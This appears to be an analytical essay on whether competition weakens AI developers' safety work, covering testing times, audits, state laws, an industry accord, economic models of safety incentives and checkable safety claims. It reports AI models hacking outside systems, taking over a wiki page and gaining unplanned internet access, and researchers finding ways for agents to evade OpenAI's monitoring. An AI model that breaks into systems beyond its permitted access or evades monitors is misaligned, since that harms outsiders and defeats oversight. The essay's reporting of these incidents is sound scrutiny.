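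If every developer followed that rule, none could have weaker safeguards than the least careful one, but all could weaken theirs to just above its level. The rule therefore prevents a race to zero but gives the least careful developer a lot of influence over the others. OpenAI's leaders also make the final decisions on safeguards and can reject the internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

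Testing time may also have fallen. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, and shorter tests are not always worse, but automated tests, like simulated driving, can miss unexpected dangers that people need time to find.

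The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Uber's managers had also received warnings before the Tempe crash. In both cases, the ignored warnings are better evidence of poor management than of competition, unless records show why the managers ignored them.

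In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

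Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Outsiders can't judge the case without seeing the messages. The effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right, because evaluators depend on employees to volunteer what the official documents leave out. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

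### Signs of more care

In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, confirmed the rating in September. It defines "Critical" as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused development over safety concerns before.

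METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments by several developers to stop development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right protections are ready. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can act on such a promise even when it is expensive. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter at the time, so the pause also counts against the simplest version of the argument that companies short of money neglect safety. But OpenAI could still raise money, and in September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion. A start-up with three months of cash left could not have paused so easily.

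Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. It argued that its safeguards were solid enough to make a pause unnecessary, and cited a 186-page risk report. This fits the racing models, in which one company's restraint doesn't make its rivals equally careful, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic's safeguards were better. OpenAI's pause may partly have been a response to the breach at Hugging Face, although OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. If the pause was partly a response, it resembles Uber's decision to stop testing after its fatal crash in Tempe more than a precaution taken in advance.

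The pause in September followed another failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI then ended all internet access for frontier models in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes procedures under which a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

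In April, Anthropic had held back a model of its own, Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. On June 9 it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed wider sales by about two months. Epoch AI later judged Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic could probably wait without losing its lead. Similarly, in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, a leader takes more precautions when the second team is far behind.

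Both companies have also let outside assessors in. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had already used such access to spend three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

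### What customers will pay for

The models that broke into other companies' systems harmed outsiders, but everyday mistakes more often harm a developer's own customers, who can pay for a safer model or stop buying. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) worked out how much safety this customer pressure produces.

In Tsoy's model, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice about a canceled booking can damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the AI model safer, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for customers.

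An agency's accident costs are proportional to 1/K^β, where K is the total amount of safety data and β measures how quickly those costs fall as data increases. For example, if β = 1, accidents might cost an agency $9 million divided by K, with K in thousands of training examples. If each thousand examples costs $10,000, the agency minimizes its total cost, 9,000,000/K + 10,000K, at K = 30, where it pays $300,000 for examples and $300,000 for accidents.

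If the provider's own training is worth 10,000 of those examples, the agency buys only 20,000 and the total stays at 30,000. The provider's spending makes the chatbot safer only after its contribution passes 30,000, when the agency has nothing left to cut.

Competition makes each agency spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. With β = 1, five agencies and moderate competition (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency collects about 50% more safety data than would maximize their combined profit. But it collects 17% less than it would with only one rival, because each agency sells less in a crowded market and so gains less from cutting its costs.

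The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on safety because it keeps only part of the value this creates. Suppose $10 million of safety training would save the agencies $15 million in total, and bargaining gives the provider half of the savings. It can raise its fees by only $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they paid for it jointly, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy also finds that a provider spends more on safety when customers pay a fixed subscription than when they pay by use, as most of Anthropic's customers do.

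A legal minimum can make the provider spend more on safety, but one set too high can drive it out of the market. Suppose the provider earns $50 million a year before safety costs and would choose to spend $10 million on safety. If the law requires $30 million, it makes less profit but stays in business. If the law requires $80 million, and safer AI lets it raise its fees by only $15 million, it loses $15 million a year and leaves the market. The agencies in the theoretical model then have no AI at all. Real customers would probably switch to another supplier, perhaps one offering an open-weight model that the regulator can't easily reach. If the minimum is very low, the agencies may cut their own safety work by as much as the provider adds.

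The model supports the view that markets reward safety, but only for ordinary errors. It leaves out catastrophes and counts harm to outsiders only if it costs an agency money. It also has a single provider, so it can't show whether rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either more careful.

### Who can punish an AI developer?

Hugging Face could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere, because OpenAI's models had attacked it as an outsider rather than as a customer. Victims of robotaxi crashes are often outsiders too, but a crash happens in public, and it is usually obvious whose car was involved. An intrusion by an AI agent may look like any other hack. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, which OpenAI had failed to disclose.

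Responsibility for an incident can be unclear even when its source is known. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system. It attributed this to a mistake by an independent testing company, whose test setup gave the model internet access, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The tester's error may have made the attack possible, but Meta had trained the model that carried it out. Investigators of the Tempe crash needed more than a year to determine that Uber's operator and software similarly shared the blame.

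On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. If those models had brought in a tenth of Anthropic's sales (a share assumed for illustration), the company would have lost about $350 million in sales over the 19 days at its third-quarter rate, minus whatever customers spent on its older models instead.

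A penalty of that size should get a developer's attention, as Cruise's loss of its permits did, but it encourages safety work only if the developer knows which work would prevent the next suspension. California told Waymo what its cars must be able to do before returning to freeways, but in early November the federal government was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models.

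The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency can act against deceptive practices under consumer protection law, so it could treat an exaggerated safety claim much as California's DMV treated Tesla's product names. The inquiry has not yet established that either company broke the law.

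State laws are more predictable:

| State | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

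These laws mainly require companies to disclose information, and the penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. As with Cruise, the information may matter more than the fine, because another agency, a customer or a court can act on it.

Companies' disclosures also depend on which models the rules cover. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal use only in some cases. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, long before any customer could have used the models.

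OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety rules, and it has backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Its support may be sincere, but rules with a fixed cost also favor large companies. A $5 million audit would equal 0.01% of OpenAI's annual sales, but a quarter of the annual sales of a start-up that sells $20 million a year. New York avoids much of this problem by exempting developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

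### An accord with no speed limit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
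- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish the audits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

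Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, so Gan calculated what would happen if all three laboratories in the racing model raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Gan's other results suggest that it would have fallen to about 46% if the laboratories had kept to the same speed, but they also raise capability research's share from 50% to 75%, mostly by taking computing power away from serving customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4%.

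Turning the four layers into law would not change this result if audits affected only safety work, because each company could still choose its own speed. In practice, audits could also affect speed. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the Critical level needs stronger safeguards before development continues, which is partly why the company paused in August. If an outside auditor decided when a model had reached that level, the audit would sometimes slow the company down.

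This effect is likely to be weak for now. Each company writes its own thresholds, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework within weeks of reaching its highest threshold. Unpublished audits also do little to reassure a rival. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress, so an accord that required them to share audit results might slow the race more than one that only required them to hire auditors.

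### Which claims could outsiders check?

Self-driving companies exaggerated how soon their cars would work. AI developers are also tempted to exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because such a warning advertises a model's power. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's warning about the model therefore had substance, though outsiders could not have known how much at the time. Anthropic made the warning more credible by holding back sales.

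According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" on schedule, though it had set the goal, defined the term and measured the result itself. It also reported that its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labor for every workday of human labor. Like a robotaxi company's total mileage, that figure measures the quantity of work but not its quality.

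Safety cases could make safety claims easier to examine. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Critics can look for the weakest step in that argument instead of having to accept or reject a general assurance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. By November the company had begun to use them, but an outsider would need to see the evidence behind them to judge how close they come to that standard.

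Some claims are much easier to check than others:

| Claim | How an assessor with inside access could check it |
|---|---|
| Every training run of a certain kind is monitored | Compare the list of runs with the monitoring records |
| A central system can stop a job within 35 seconds | Order a halt without warning and time it |
| A fixed share of computing power goes to safety | Agree on a definition, then audit the records of chip use |
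| The company reports every serious incident | Compare internal incident logs with reports to regulators |
| The next model will not cause a catastrophe | Examine the safety case, since no test can settle it |

OpenAI's claim about its monitoring shows why inside access matters. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had been "especially focused" on internal use of its frontier models and on their reinforcement learning runs. METR reported in October that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began. The two statements may refer to different dates or different systems, but without METR's access, nobody outside OpenAI would have had reason to question OpenAI's account.
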